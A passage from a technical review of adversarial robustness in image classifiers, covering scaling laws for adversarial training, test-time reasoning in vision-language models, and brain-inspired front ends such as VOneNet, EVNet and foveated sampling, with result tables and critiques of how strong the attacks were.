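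Suppose there are two classes. Network A gives the right class a probability of 90% before the attack and 60% after it, while network B gives it 70% both times. The cross-entropy is 0.11 for A and 0.36 for B, and the divergence is 0.23 for A and zero for B. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues use, the total loss is 1.24 for A and 0.36 for B, so training favours the steadier but less confident network. With β = 0.5, A has the lower loss, at 0.22.

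Either form of adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, partly because the network must rely less on features that are useful but fragile. In the two-measurement example, the classifier that does best under attack relies almost entirely on measurement a. It misclassifies about 2% of unaltered images, while the most accurate classifier on those images misclassifies almost none.

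The size of the loss varies with the task. In Bunzel's comparisons with ordinary networks of the same design, defended networks lost an average of 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the L2 limit and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 under the L∞ limit. These averages cover only nine and ten networks, respectively. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many images per class, which probably makes it harder to classify images without relying on fragile features.

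Training on more images recovers part of the loss. The table lists CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench at the L∞ limit of 8/255. The first number in each network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a basic design.

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
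| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper and have the same design. The one trained with extra photographs was 5.8 points more accurate on clean images and 8.7 points more accurate under attack, so more data can improve both. The 2024 network is only about a point less accurate on clean images than RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10, though the ordinary network is much smaller. The ten most robust networks are still, on average, 5.85 points less accurate than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of any design, which reaches 99.5%.

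### Scaling laws for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues produced the 2024 network while trying to measure how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of the data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images that imitate CIFAR-10. They showed each network almost every image only once, so a larger dataset always meant new images.

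The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. The measure of quality was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero when they match. The seven settings had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. After more than 230 training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas for the loss on attacked test images. The main one has the form

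L = A/Nᵘ + B/Dᵛ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E depend on image quality, with E = E₀ · (1 + FID)ʳ. The fitted E is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect ones.

Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations (FLOPs), compared with the usual 6 · N · D for language models. The factor is larger because each filter works at many positions in the image and each image passes through the network many times. With perfect images, minimising L for a fixed amount of computation means that N should grow as the 0.48th power of computation and D as the 0.52nd. A hundred times more computation should therefore go into a network about 9 times as large and a dataset about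 11 times as large. A simpler fit to the lowest-quality images gave powers of 0.73 for N and 0.27 for D, since adding low-quality images helps less.

By this calculation, the WideResNet-70-16 of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then trained the WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them distinct, mixing in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. This took more than 10²¹ FLOPs and raised robust accuracy to 73.71%.

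The fitted formula implies that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, nearly a billion times the computation used for Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. They equate this to running 25,000 of the leading AI processors of 2024 for 3,000 years.

These predictions extrapolate a long way from networks of one type on one dataset, and they depend on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three approaches, and the simplest has no term for loss that more computation cannot remove. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is lower than the 0.55 and 0.56 that the other two treat as the minimum for the same images at any amount of computation. The training runs alone therefore do not establish whether or where robustness levels off.

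The scaling laws and the record are both from 2024, and the record had not been beaten as of April 2026. On CIFAR-100, the top network on RobustBench was from 2023 and had a robust accuracy of about 42.7%.

### Images that no longer fit their label

To find out whether the plateau is due to the networks or the test, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified the attacked versions and marked each answer as confident or not, then did the same with the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

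If people labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%. The figure for GPT-4 would be 85.31%. An image counted as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so confidently. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning they no longer showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

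Human accuracy, at 90.46%, closely matches the predicted plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the shortfall of about ten points from perfect accuracy to invalid images, but some images are hard to recognise at 32×32 pixels even without an attack. People labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly and did about 25% better on the unaltered versions, so they still got more than a tenth of the unaltered images wrong. Such errors would account for at least three of the ten points.

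The study is also small, and its participants were not independent. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% does not measure how well people withstand attacks designed for them. Earlier work by Guy Gaziv and others found that perturbations from a robust network fool people more easily. A more robust network might therefore produce more invalid images, and the ceiling could be below 90%.

### More data without adversarial training

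The scaling laws describe the effect of adding more images when a network trains on attacked versions of them. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of ordinary training data in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 existing models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, as ImageNet classifiers. Some, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learn from pictures paired with text, but in this test they only had to choose one of 1,000 labels.

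Zimmerli and colleagues use the word "attack" broadly. Their six categories of attack are random colour changes, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the image, manipulations with objects from another dataset, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the renditions of ImageNet-R. None of these uses gradients or has a size limit, and most are corruptions or natural shifts. The results therefore do not show how the models would perform under an L∞ attack.

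The attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled images that a model gets wrong after the change. It fell by 3.16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data and by 13.39 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But large models usually come with large datasets, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

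Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion training images lowers the success rate by 13.5 points under the first estimate, but by only 2 under the joint formula. Data quality may matter more than quantity. DINOv2-G had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images, and two SigLIP models came close after training on about 155 times as many. The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so these slopes do not isolate the effect of data.

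### More computation at the time of use

A classifier normally produces its label in one pass, but a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, can compute for longer before it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the extra computation makes vision-language models more robust, but did not test plain classifiers.

The comparison covered three versions of LLaVA. The original had no adversarial training. The second, FARE, had light adversarial training of its image encoder, with perturbations limited to 2/255. The third, Delta2, had adversarial training throughout, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

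In one experiment, a white-box PGD attack altered a picture so that the model would give a chosen wrong answer, such as "cube" for a football. The experiment added computation by lengthening the prompt with instructions to trust a written description over the picture and up to five repetitions of that description. With the perturbation limited to 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2, but only from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE and from 6.2 to 7.4 for the original model. With a limit of 16/255, the average for FARE rose from 18.8 to 27.2, and no attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps.

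The number of steps measures the attacker's effort, not the share of images that stay safe. The description also gave away the right answer. A second experiment, closer to classification, used 200 images with transferred perturbations of up to 16/255. The models chose among 30 answers, either immediately or after written reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy on clean images, without → with reasoning | Accuracy on attacked images, without → with reasoning |
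|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps robust models most. For FARE and Delta2, however, reasoning helped about as much on clean images as on attacked ones. Reasoning seems to have made them better at the task in general, and adversarial training let them keep that benefit under attack, while the original model kept only about half of it. Two much larger models without adversarial training, choosing among 1,000 answers, gained 0.5 and 5 points on attacked images, but neither gain met the study's standard for statistical significance. Extra computation at this stage therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

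### Why robust accuracy levels off

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be low because networks need more data and computation, or because the L∞ test includes invalid images, which nobody could label correctly. The best network falls 26.3 points short of 100%. By a rough estimate from the human study, 7.3 of those points come from invalid images and 19 from images that people can still recognise, so removing the invalid images would leave most of the gap. On the valid images alone, the network scores 79.5% and people an estimated 96.5%.

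More data and computation would probably narrow that gap, as they have since 2017, but the amounts needed for each further gain are rising rapidly. From 2023 to 2024, a gain of three points took six times as many distinct synthetic images and a larger network.

The flaw in the test matters more for the predicted ceiling. Mądry and colleagues chose the L∞ limit as a stand-in for visual similarity, and the objective uses the original label for every image within that limit. When an altered image no longer fits that label, the objective penalises the network for a correct answer. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks during training also produce such invalid images. Repeating the scaling study with a smaller ε would help to show whether they cause the plateau. If they do, the plateau should rise, because fewer images would lose their original label.

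Because scaling alone takes so much compute, Bartoldson and colleagues call for more efficient training methods and better network designs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes one attempt at a better design, which adds a component that strengthens some of an adversarially trained network's internal responses and weakens others. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

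## Front ends modelled on the retina and primary visual cortex

Another way to redesign a network is to replace its first layers with a front end that imitates the early stages of biological vision. Designers set the front end's filters in advance, using measurements of nerve cells in monkeys, and training adjusts only the layers that follow. This training does not require generating attacks, so it avoids most of the extra computation that adversarial training needs.

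### Early vision in primates

Photoreceptors in the retina turn light into electrical signals. Ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, each collect signals from a small area of the image, called the receptive field. They respond to the difference in light between the centre of this area and its outer part. Their fibres lead to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay deep in the brain, which passes the signals to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head.

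Two pathways run in parallel through the retina and LGN. Cells in the parvocellular (P) pathway have small receptive fields and compare colours, for example red in the centre with green around it. Cells in the magnocellular (M) pathway have larger receptive fields and do not distinguish colours. They respond strongly to faint contrast, but their responses level off sooner as contrast rises.

Many V1 cells respond to bars or edges of a particular orientation and width. A simple cell responds only if the light and dark parts fall in the right places within its receptive field, while a complex cell still responds if they shift slightly.

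### VOneNet: a fixed model of V1

The first of these designs grew out of a finding that networks whose internal responses better predicted those of neurons in macaque V1 were also more accurate under weak white-box attacks. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), by Dapello, Marques and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 across 30 trained networks, based on the responses of 102 neurons to 450 images. The three adversarially trained networks explained the most variation in the neurons' responses, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them.

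To test whether imitating V1 would make a network more robust, Dapello and colleagues built VOneNet. It replaces the first block of an ordinary network with four steps:

1. *Fixed filters.* The image passes through 512 Gabor filters, each a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. Their orientations, stripe widths and sizes follow distributions measured in primate V1. Each filter reads one colour channel.
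2. *Simple and complex cells.* Half the channels imitate simple cells, which set negative responses to zero. The others imitate complex cells, which combine two filters whose stripes differ by a quarter of a cycle. If the two responses are 3 and 4, their squares add up to 25. Shifting the stripes in the image might change the responses to 5 and 0, but the sum would still be 25.
3. *Noise.* Recorded neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture, and the variance of their spike counts roughly equals the mean. VOneNet therefore adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the response. The average response is 0.324 spikes, so the noise at that level has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the signal.
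4. *A trained connection.* A small trainable layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the rest of the network expects.

The noise stays on during both training and use. The table compares VOneNet with an ordinary ResNet-50 and two other defences. "Attacks" is the average accuracy over six PGD settings, with limits of 1/1020 and 1/255 in L∞ and similarly weak limits in L2 and L1.

| ResNet-50 version | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions |
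|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ limit of 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| ANT with stylised images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

VOneNet was almost as accurate as the adversarially trained network under these attacks, and much more accurate on clean images. It was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary network on corrupted images, where adversarial training reduced accuracy. The V1 front end also made AlexNet and CORnet-S more accurate under attack.

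These limits are very small. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and even 1/255 is only a quarter of RobustBench's L∞ limit for ImageNet.

### EVNet: adding the retina and LGN

VOneNet leaves out the processing that takes place before V1. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a model of the retina and LGN in front of the V1 stage. They call the result EVNet, for Early Vision Network. The added stage has three P channels (red–green, green–red and blue–yellow) and one colourless M channel, and it works as follows:

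1. *Light adaptation.* Subtract the image's mean brightness m from every pixel value x and divide by m, giving (x − m)/m. Pixels of 50, 100 and 150 become −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Doubling the brightness of the whole image gives 100, 200 and 300, which become the same three numbers.
2. *Difference of Gaussians.* Compare the centre of each receptive field with its surroundings, using a narrow bell-shaped filter minus a wide one: exp(−r²/r_c²) − k·exp(−r²/r_s²). Here r is the distance from the centre, r_c and r_s are the two widths, and k is the strength of the surround.
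3. *Contrast normalisation.* Divide each response D by a measure of local contrast: D/(c + s)ⁿ, where s is the root mean square of nearby responses, and c and n are constants.
4. *Noise.* Add random noise to the result. The V1 stage adds more, so that the combined variance matches that of V1 neurons.

For example, if a row of pixels entering the second step has the values 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, subtracting from each inner pixel the average of its two neighbours gives 0, −5, 5 and 0, so only the edge remains. In EVNet, the centre has a radius of about 1.3 pixels for P cells and 2 for M cells, so the P channels preserve finer detail.

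The third step compresses strong contrast, especially in the M pathway. With the constants Piper and colleagues use, raising both D and s from 0.1 to 0.4 multiplies the P response by 3.1 but the M response by only 2.25. They chose the constants with an automatic search that compared the model's cells with real LGN cells on six average properties. The match is uneven. The model's P cells have a centre radius of 0.041 degrees of visual angle, compared with 0.042 in monkeys, but the area that excites them has a radius of only 0.094 degrees, compared with 0.236 in monkeys.

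The table below compares EVNet with a VOneNet retrained for the same paper, which includes finer filters than the original. All the networks are versions of ResNet-50. "Attacks" now covers 12 settings, four limits in each of the three norms, and "restyled images" covers five sets of drawings, cartoons, paintings and similar pictures.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | Restyled images |
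|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 8.3% | 39.1% | 33.3% |
| VOneNet | 72.9% | 26.1% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| EVNet | 70.4% | 28.3% | 41.9% | 38.1% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 39.5% |

Adding models of the retina and LGN improved accuracy under attack by 2.2 percentage points and accuracy on corrupted images by 1.5, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. With a smaller network, EfficientNet-B0, the full EVNet front end raised accuracy on corrupted images from 30.3% to 34.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 68.1% to 61.4%.

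Results varied widely within each average. EVNet scored 10.4 points higher than the ordinary network on noise but 5.5 points lower on weather corruptions. Among the restyled images, its largest gain was on ImageNet-Drawing, where accuracy rose from 20.9% to 33.9%. Software produced those drawings by altering ImageNet photographs, so they are not a natural shift. On the two sets from new sources, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 38.1% on ImageNet-R and fell from 23.3% to 22.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

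Accuracy under attack also depends heavily on the limit, as the L∞ results show:

| L∞ limit | Ordinary ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The pattern is the same for L2 and L1, and no network exceeds 0.2% accuracy at the largest limit in any norm. The six weakest settings account for 95% of EVNet's average. At 4/255, EVNet scores 3.0% under PGD, while the best ImageNet network available from RobustBench scores 59.68% under the stronger AutoAttack. That network is much larger, but size alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. These front ends therefore protect against very small perturbations but offer almost no protection at the limits researchers normally use.

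### Whether the parallel pathways matter

EVNet combines many features of early vision, so its overall results don't show which ones help. Piper and colleagues therefore trained variants with one component removed. They used only the six weakest attack settings to test these variants, so the accuracies under attack are higher than those given earlier. The score averages accuracy under attack, on corrupted images and on restyled images.

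| Version | Score | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EVNet | 44.6 | 70.5% | 53.8% | 41.9% |
| Without M cells | 44.8 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 42.2% |
| Without P cells | 38.4 | 60.7% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| Without light adaptation | 44.3 | 69.8% | 55.1% | 40.4% |
| Without contrast normalisation | 44.4 | 70.7% | 53.5% | 41.7% |
| Without retina and LGN noise | 42.6 | 72.6% | 48.5% | 41.9% |
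| Without the V1 stage | 44.3 | 71.6% | 51.8% | 42.7% |
| VOneNet, for comparison | 42.7 | 72.9% | 50.5% | 40.4% |

Removing the M pathway made almost no difference to EVNet's robustness, so the robustness does not depend on having two pathways. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments against parallel pathways as a source of robustness.

Removing the P pathway lowered the score by about six points and clean accuracy by about ten. But the P pathway provides three of the four channels, all the colour and the finest detail, so removing it takes away much of the information the network needs to recognise objects. Under attack, the full EVNet keeps 76% of its clean accuracy, and the version without the P pathway keeps 77%. The P pathway therefore seems to help with recognition in general rather than with resistance to attack.

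The M pathway might still be useful in a different design. EVNet does not model timing and classifies still images, so it could not show any benefit for moving ones. It also keeps the pathways separate only briefly, since each Gabor filter takes input from one of the four channels but the next layer mixes the results. Piper and colleagues note that the small effect of M cells fits the classical view that these cells contribute little to the brain areas for object recognition, though some recent research contradicts this view.

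Most of the other components were also dispensable. Without the V1 stage, EVNet was slightly more accurate on clean and corrupted images but lost two points under attack. A retina and LGN model alone thus does about as well overall as the complete front end. Only removing its noise or the P cells lowered the score by more than half a point.

### How much comes from noise and how much from filtering

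The EVNet variant "without retina and LGN noise" still contains noise, because Piper and colleagues increased the noise in the V1 stage to compensate. The experiment therefore tests the effect of where the noise is added, not whether noise is necessary. Moving all the noise to the V1 stage lowered accuracy under attack from 53.8% to 48.5%, which is below VOneNet's 50.5%. EVNet's advantage over VOneNet under attack therefore depends on adding noise before the V1 filters, since the extra filtering alone does not provide it.

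When Dapello and colleagues removed all the noise from VOneNet, its accuracy under attack dropped by 30.6 points to about 20.5%, compared with 16.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The filters alone therefore account for about 4 of the 35 points that VOneNet gained. Adding the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 improved average robustness by less than half as much as VOneNet did. The filters and the noise help much more together than separately. One possible reason is that a trainable first block, unlike fixed filters, can adapt to the noise by making its responses stand out, which might also make an attacker's changes stand out.

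For corruptions, the roles of the filters and the noise are reversed. Removing the noise raised VOneNet's accuracy on corrupted images from 40.0% to about 41.5%, so the filters must be responsible for the gain over the ordinary network's 38.8%. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, found further evidence for this with an earlier, noiseless version of their retina model. On small ImageNet pictures, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under corruption by a relative 12.7%. Adding the V1 stage increased the gain to 18.1%.

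Different filters also protect against different changes. Removing VOneNet's finest filters raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.9 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8. Removing complex cells lowered accuracy under attack by 4.5 points but barely changed accuracy on corrupted images. Removing simple cells lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 4.8 points. Drawing the filters' properties from uniform distributions, instead of those measured in V1, had little effect on either accuracy, so the general form of the filters may matter more than a close match to V1.

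### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients before each PGD step to reduce gradient masking from the noise, and Piper and colleagues did the same. Both groups confirmed that more steps make the attack stronger and that accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation limit grows. On 500 images, Piper and colleagues found that using more than about 32 steps made the attack only a little stronger, and that averaging 64 gradients instead of ten lowered accuracy only slightly.

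A more informative test is to turn the noise off after training, so that the network gives the same answer every time and the attacker gets exact gradients. Dapello and colleagues found that VOneNet kept more than half of its gain in this condition. Most of the benefit therefore comes from what the later layers learn while training with noise, and the rest from noise disrupting the attack. This agrees with Ford and colleagues' account, in which moderate robustness to noise moves the decision boundary a short distance away, and would also explain why the gain disappears at larger limits. But the position of the noise matters, since ANT adds noise to the training images and gained less than one point under the same attacks.

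These checks make it unlikely that gradient masking explains the whole effect, but they don't establish the exact accuracies, because Piper and colleagues used neither AutoAttack nor black-box or transferred attacks. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack can lower a network's score by more than the two or three points that separate EVNet from VOneNet. Running AutoAttack with the noise turned off would show how much robustness the trained layers have.

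### Combining EVNet with data augmentation

Since the front end and data augmentation seem to help with different problems, Piper and colleagues also trained all three networks with PRIME augmentation.

| Trained with PRIME | Score | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | Restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 76.0% | 14.3% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| VOneNet | 42.1 | 74.0% | 28.7% | 53.4% | 44.3% |
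| EVNet | 42.7 | 72.0% | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% |

These figures use all 12 attack settings, so the score of 42.7 should be compared with 36.1 for EVNet without PRIME. Adding the front end to PRIME raised the score by 6.2 points, but nearly nine-tenths of this gain came from accuracy under attack, mostly under the weakest attacks. The front end added only 0.6 points on corrupted images, whereas PRIME raised EVNet's accuracy on them by more than 11 points.

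The combined network therefore gets its robustness to corruption from training and its robustness to very small attacks from the front end, but its clean accuracy is four points lower than with PRIME alone. Adding the retina and LGN to VOneNet contributed only 0.6 points to the combined score. Piper and colleagues point out that the combination scores higher than adversarial training, at 34.4. That ranking depends on giving corruptions and restyled images two-thirds of the weight, because adversarial training still does slightly better under attack.

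### Sparse contrast and the effect of removing colour

Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025) model the retina alone in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*. They convert each picture to grey or to opposing colour pairs, or leave its colours unchanged. They then blur it five times in succession and subtract the average of the blurred versions, which leaves mainly the edges. An optional last step sets the weakest responses to zero. The method adds no noise, so it tests only the filtering.

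In a small experiment with CIFAR-100, the method made a ConvNeXt-Tiny more robust overall, but it did not help with impulse noise, some blurs, elastic distortion, pixelation or JPEG compression. When training also used CutMix, an augmentation method, it did help with impulse noise and pixelation.

Most of the experiments tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The networks trained on clear daytime pictures, and their scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Across fog, rain, snow and night, the best version of the method raised DeepLabV3+'s score from 23.6 to 34.6. However, the method lowered the scores of two stronger networks, SegFormer from 41.1 to at most 38.9 and InternImage from 72.0 to at most 68.4.

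A control experiment with a smaller DeepLabV3+ separates the effect of colour from that of the retinal filter:

| Input | Night | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 9.6 | 36.1 | 25.3 |
| Colour, contrast filter | 14.5 | 38.8 | 27.0 |
| Grey | 17.1 | 47.2 | 34.7 |
| Grey, contrast filter | 19.1 | 44.9 | 31.9 |

Converting the images to greyscale helped more than filtering them. On greyscale images, the contrast filter improved results slightly at night and worsened them in fog and snow. At least for this network, much of the apparent benefit of retinal processing may therefore come from discarding colours that change with the weather and lighting.

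### A retinal filter that masks gradients

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, model the electrical connections between neighbouring photoreceptors, known as gap junctions. Each pixel becomes one photoreceptor with a voltage V. Current flows into photoreceptor i from its neighbour j in proportion to the difference between their voltages:

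I = g · (V_j − V_i)

If a pixel is brighter than its neighbours, current flows between them and brings their voltages closer together. A larger g strengthens this smoothing. The simulation runs for 300 milliseconds, and each photoreceptor's peak voltage becomes the new pixel value. An ordinary network then classifies the filtered image.

On grey CIFAR-10 images, with an L∞ limit of 0.03 (about 8/255), a ResNet-50 with this filter scored 47.5% under PGD. Training with random black and white pixels raised this to 83.1%, and an Inception-V3 reached 85.0%. Both are well above the best RobustBench network's 73.71%.

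The explanation is that Yue and colleagues computed each perturbation using the network without the filter, then filtered the altered picture before classification. Perturbations computed this way may contain many changes that alternate from pixel to pixel, which smoothing cancels. An attacker who accounts for the filter can choose smoother changes that survive it.

Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a network of 600 layers, one for each half-millisecond, so that gradients could pass through it. The robustness to FGSM and PGD then disappeared. They conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient, and argue that the brain may benefit in a similar way because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. That argument does not help a classifier, because a white-box attacker can compute gradients through every part of the system, even where the brain has no feedback path.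 The high scores therefore measure resistance to attacks that don't account for the filter.

### Training on recorded brain responses

Instead of building a model of the visual system by hand, researchers can train a network to respond like real neurons. The loss then has two parts:

L = classification loss + λ · mismatch with recorded responses

The weight λ sets how strongly the recordings influence training. Zhe Li and others used this approach in 2019 with recordings from mouse V1. According to Dapello and colleagues, it made networks trained on greyscale CIFAR images more robust to noise and white-box attacks. In 2021, Shahd Safarani and others used recordings from monkey visual cortex in a related method, which trains one network to classify images and predict neural responses at the same time.

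Dapello and colleagues raise two objections to the mouse study. Mice see much less sharply than monkeys or people, so their V1 may be a poor guide to human object recognition. Also, when a network learns from recordings as a whole, researchers cannot easily tell which property of V1 made it more robust. In VOneNet, they can remove the noise or the complex cells and measure the effect.

The results of those removals also count against the idea behind brain-guided training, that greater similarity to V1 makes a network more robust. VOneNet predicts the recorded neurons about equally well with and without noise, but its accuracy under attack differs by 30.6 points between the two versions. Piper and colleagues compared the EVNet variants with V1 neurons on 22 properties, such as preferred stripe width and receptive field size, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. Removing the M cells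 lowered this score from 0.826 to 0.763 and left robustness unchanged. Removing the P cells raised the score to 0.845, the highest of the variants they report, but that variant was the least robust. Removing the P cells also raised shape bias from 48.9% to 77.8%, so neither similarity to V1 nor reliance on shape predicted which EVNet variant would be more robust.

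## Foveated sampling, several scales and repeated glances

VOneNet and EVNet apply the same filters to every part of a picture, but the eye samples a scene unevenly. This is called foveation, after the fovea, the small area of the retina where cones (the photoreceptors for colour) are densest. Neighbouring cones are about 27 seconds of arc apart at the centre of gaze and sparser further out, as Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) describe in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*. People sense less than 1% of the visual field in fine detail, according to Shah and Raj (2023) in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*. To see the rest of a scene sharply, the eye jumps from one fixation point to another.

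### How uneven sampling could weaken an attack

A perturbation computed for an ordinary classifier relies on every pixel reaching the network at full resolution. Coarse sampling averages neighbouring pixels, so it cancels changes that alternate from pixel to pixel, such as +8, −8, +8 and −8 on four neighbours, as the gap-junction filter does. Foveation also enlarges the image's centre and discards pixels near the edge, which distorts the attacker's pattern.

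Repeated glances can also help when a perturbation is computed for only one fixation point. Suppose a classifier averages its scores over five fixation points, and the correct class leads by 4 at each. The perturbation might reduce the lead by 6 at its target point but by only 1 at the other four. The average lead then falls from 4 to 2, and the label stays correct.

None of this stops an attacker who knows how the system samples. Adding 8 to all four neighbours raises their average by 8, and the attacker can compute one gradient through all five glances. Results therefore depend heavily on whether the attack targeted the whole system or an ordinary network.

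### Retinal resampling and parallel scales

Reddy and colleagues tested two models. The *retinal fixations* model resamples the image densely around a fixation point and sparsely elsewhere. It keeps the image the same size and passes it to an ordinary ResNet.

The *cortical fixations* model imitates V1, where neurons that respond to the same place have receptive fields of several sizes. It cuts four squares, 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels wide, around the fixation point in a picture 320 pixels wide. It resizes them all to 40×40 pixels and processes each in a separate branch, and a final layer classifies the combined outputs. The four branches together use about as much computation as one ResNet. Both models train with random fixation points and average their scores over five fixed points when tested.

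The comparison includes an ordinary ResNet and a *coarse fixations* baseline, which averages a ResNet's scores over five ordinary crops. ImageNet10 has ten visually distinct ImageNet classes, and ImageNet100 has 100 random ones. The table gives clean accuracy.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet10 | ImageNet100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 88.1% | 89.4% | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Coarse fixations | 87.7% | 91.2% | 78.4% | 61.3% |
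| Retinal fixations | 88.9% | 90.2% | 78.2% | 62.9% |
| Cortical fixations | 85.2% | 88.6% | 73.6% | 56.3% |

Retinal sampling thus costs almost no clean accuracy, while the cortical model loses up to five percentage points compared with the better baseline.

Most of the attacks used five steps of PGD, with gradients computed through the sampling. For ε up to 0.02, or about 5/255, both models usually beat the better baseline, by up to about 30 percentage points. At larger ε, neither made a significant difference. On ImageNet10, the retinal model's accuracy under L∞ attacks was 84.0% at ε = 0.005, 60.0% at 0.01, 23.6% at 0.02 and 1.4% at 0.05. The cortical model scored 34.4% at 0.02 and 9.8% at 0.05. These scores are generous because an attack counted as successful only if it pushed the correct class out of the model's top three of the ten classes.

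On CIFAR-10, both models were more robust than the baselines but less robust than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. At ε = 0.05, the two models' accuracy was about zero, while the adversarially trained network scored 31.3%.

Reddy and colleagues then removed parts of each mechanism. Shrinking and enlarging the picture evenly made the network less robust than the better baseline, so retinal sampling seems to help because it is uneven. They suggest that uneven sampling leads the network to learn larger features. In the cortical model, splitting the network into branches without giving them different scales did not help. Using only the largest, most reduced square helped somewhat, and using all four scales helped more. Applying retinal sampling before the cortical squares was no better than using either mechanism alone.

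Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these gains. At ε = 0.005, PGD on the retinal model reduced accuracy to 56%, while perturbations transferred from an ordinary ResNet left it at 93%. If the gradients had been misleading, the transferred attack might have reduced accuracy more than PGD did. But the tests predate AutoAttack's wide adoption, and the main PGD attacks used at most 20 steps. Reddy and colleagues ran some other, longer attacks, of up to 1,000 steps, but they ran the longest on only one image.

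### Training on foveated images

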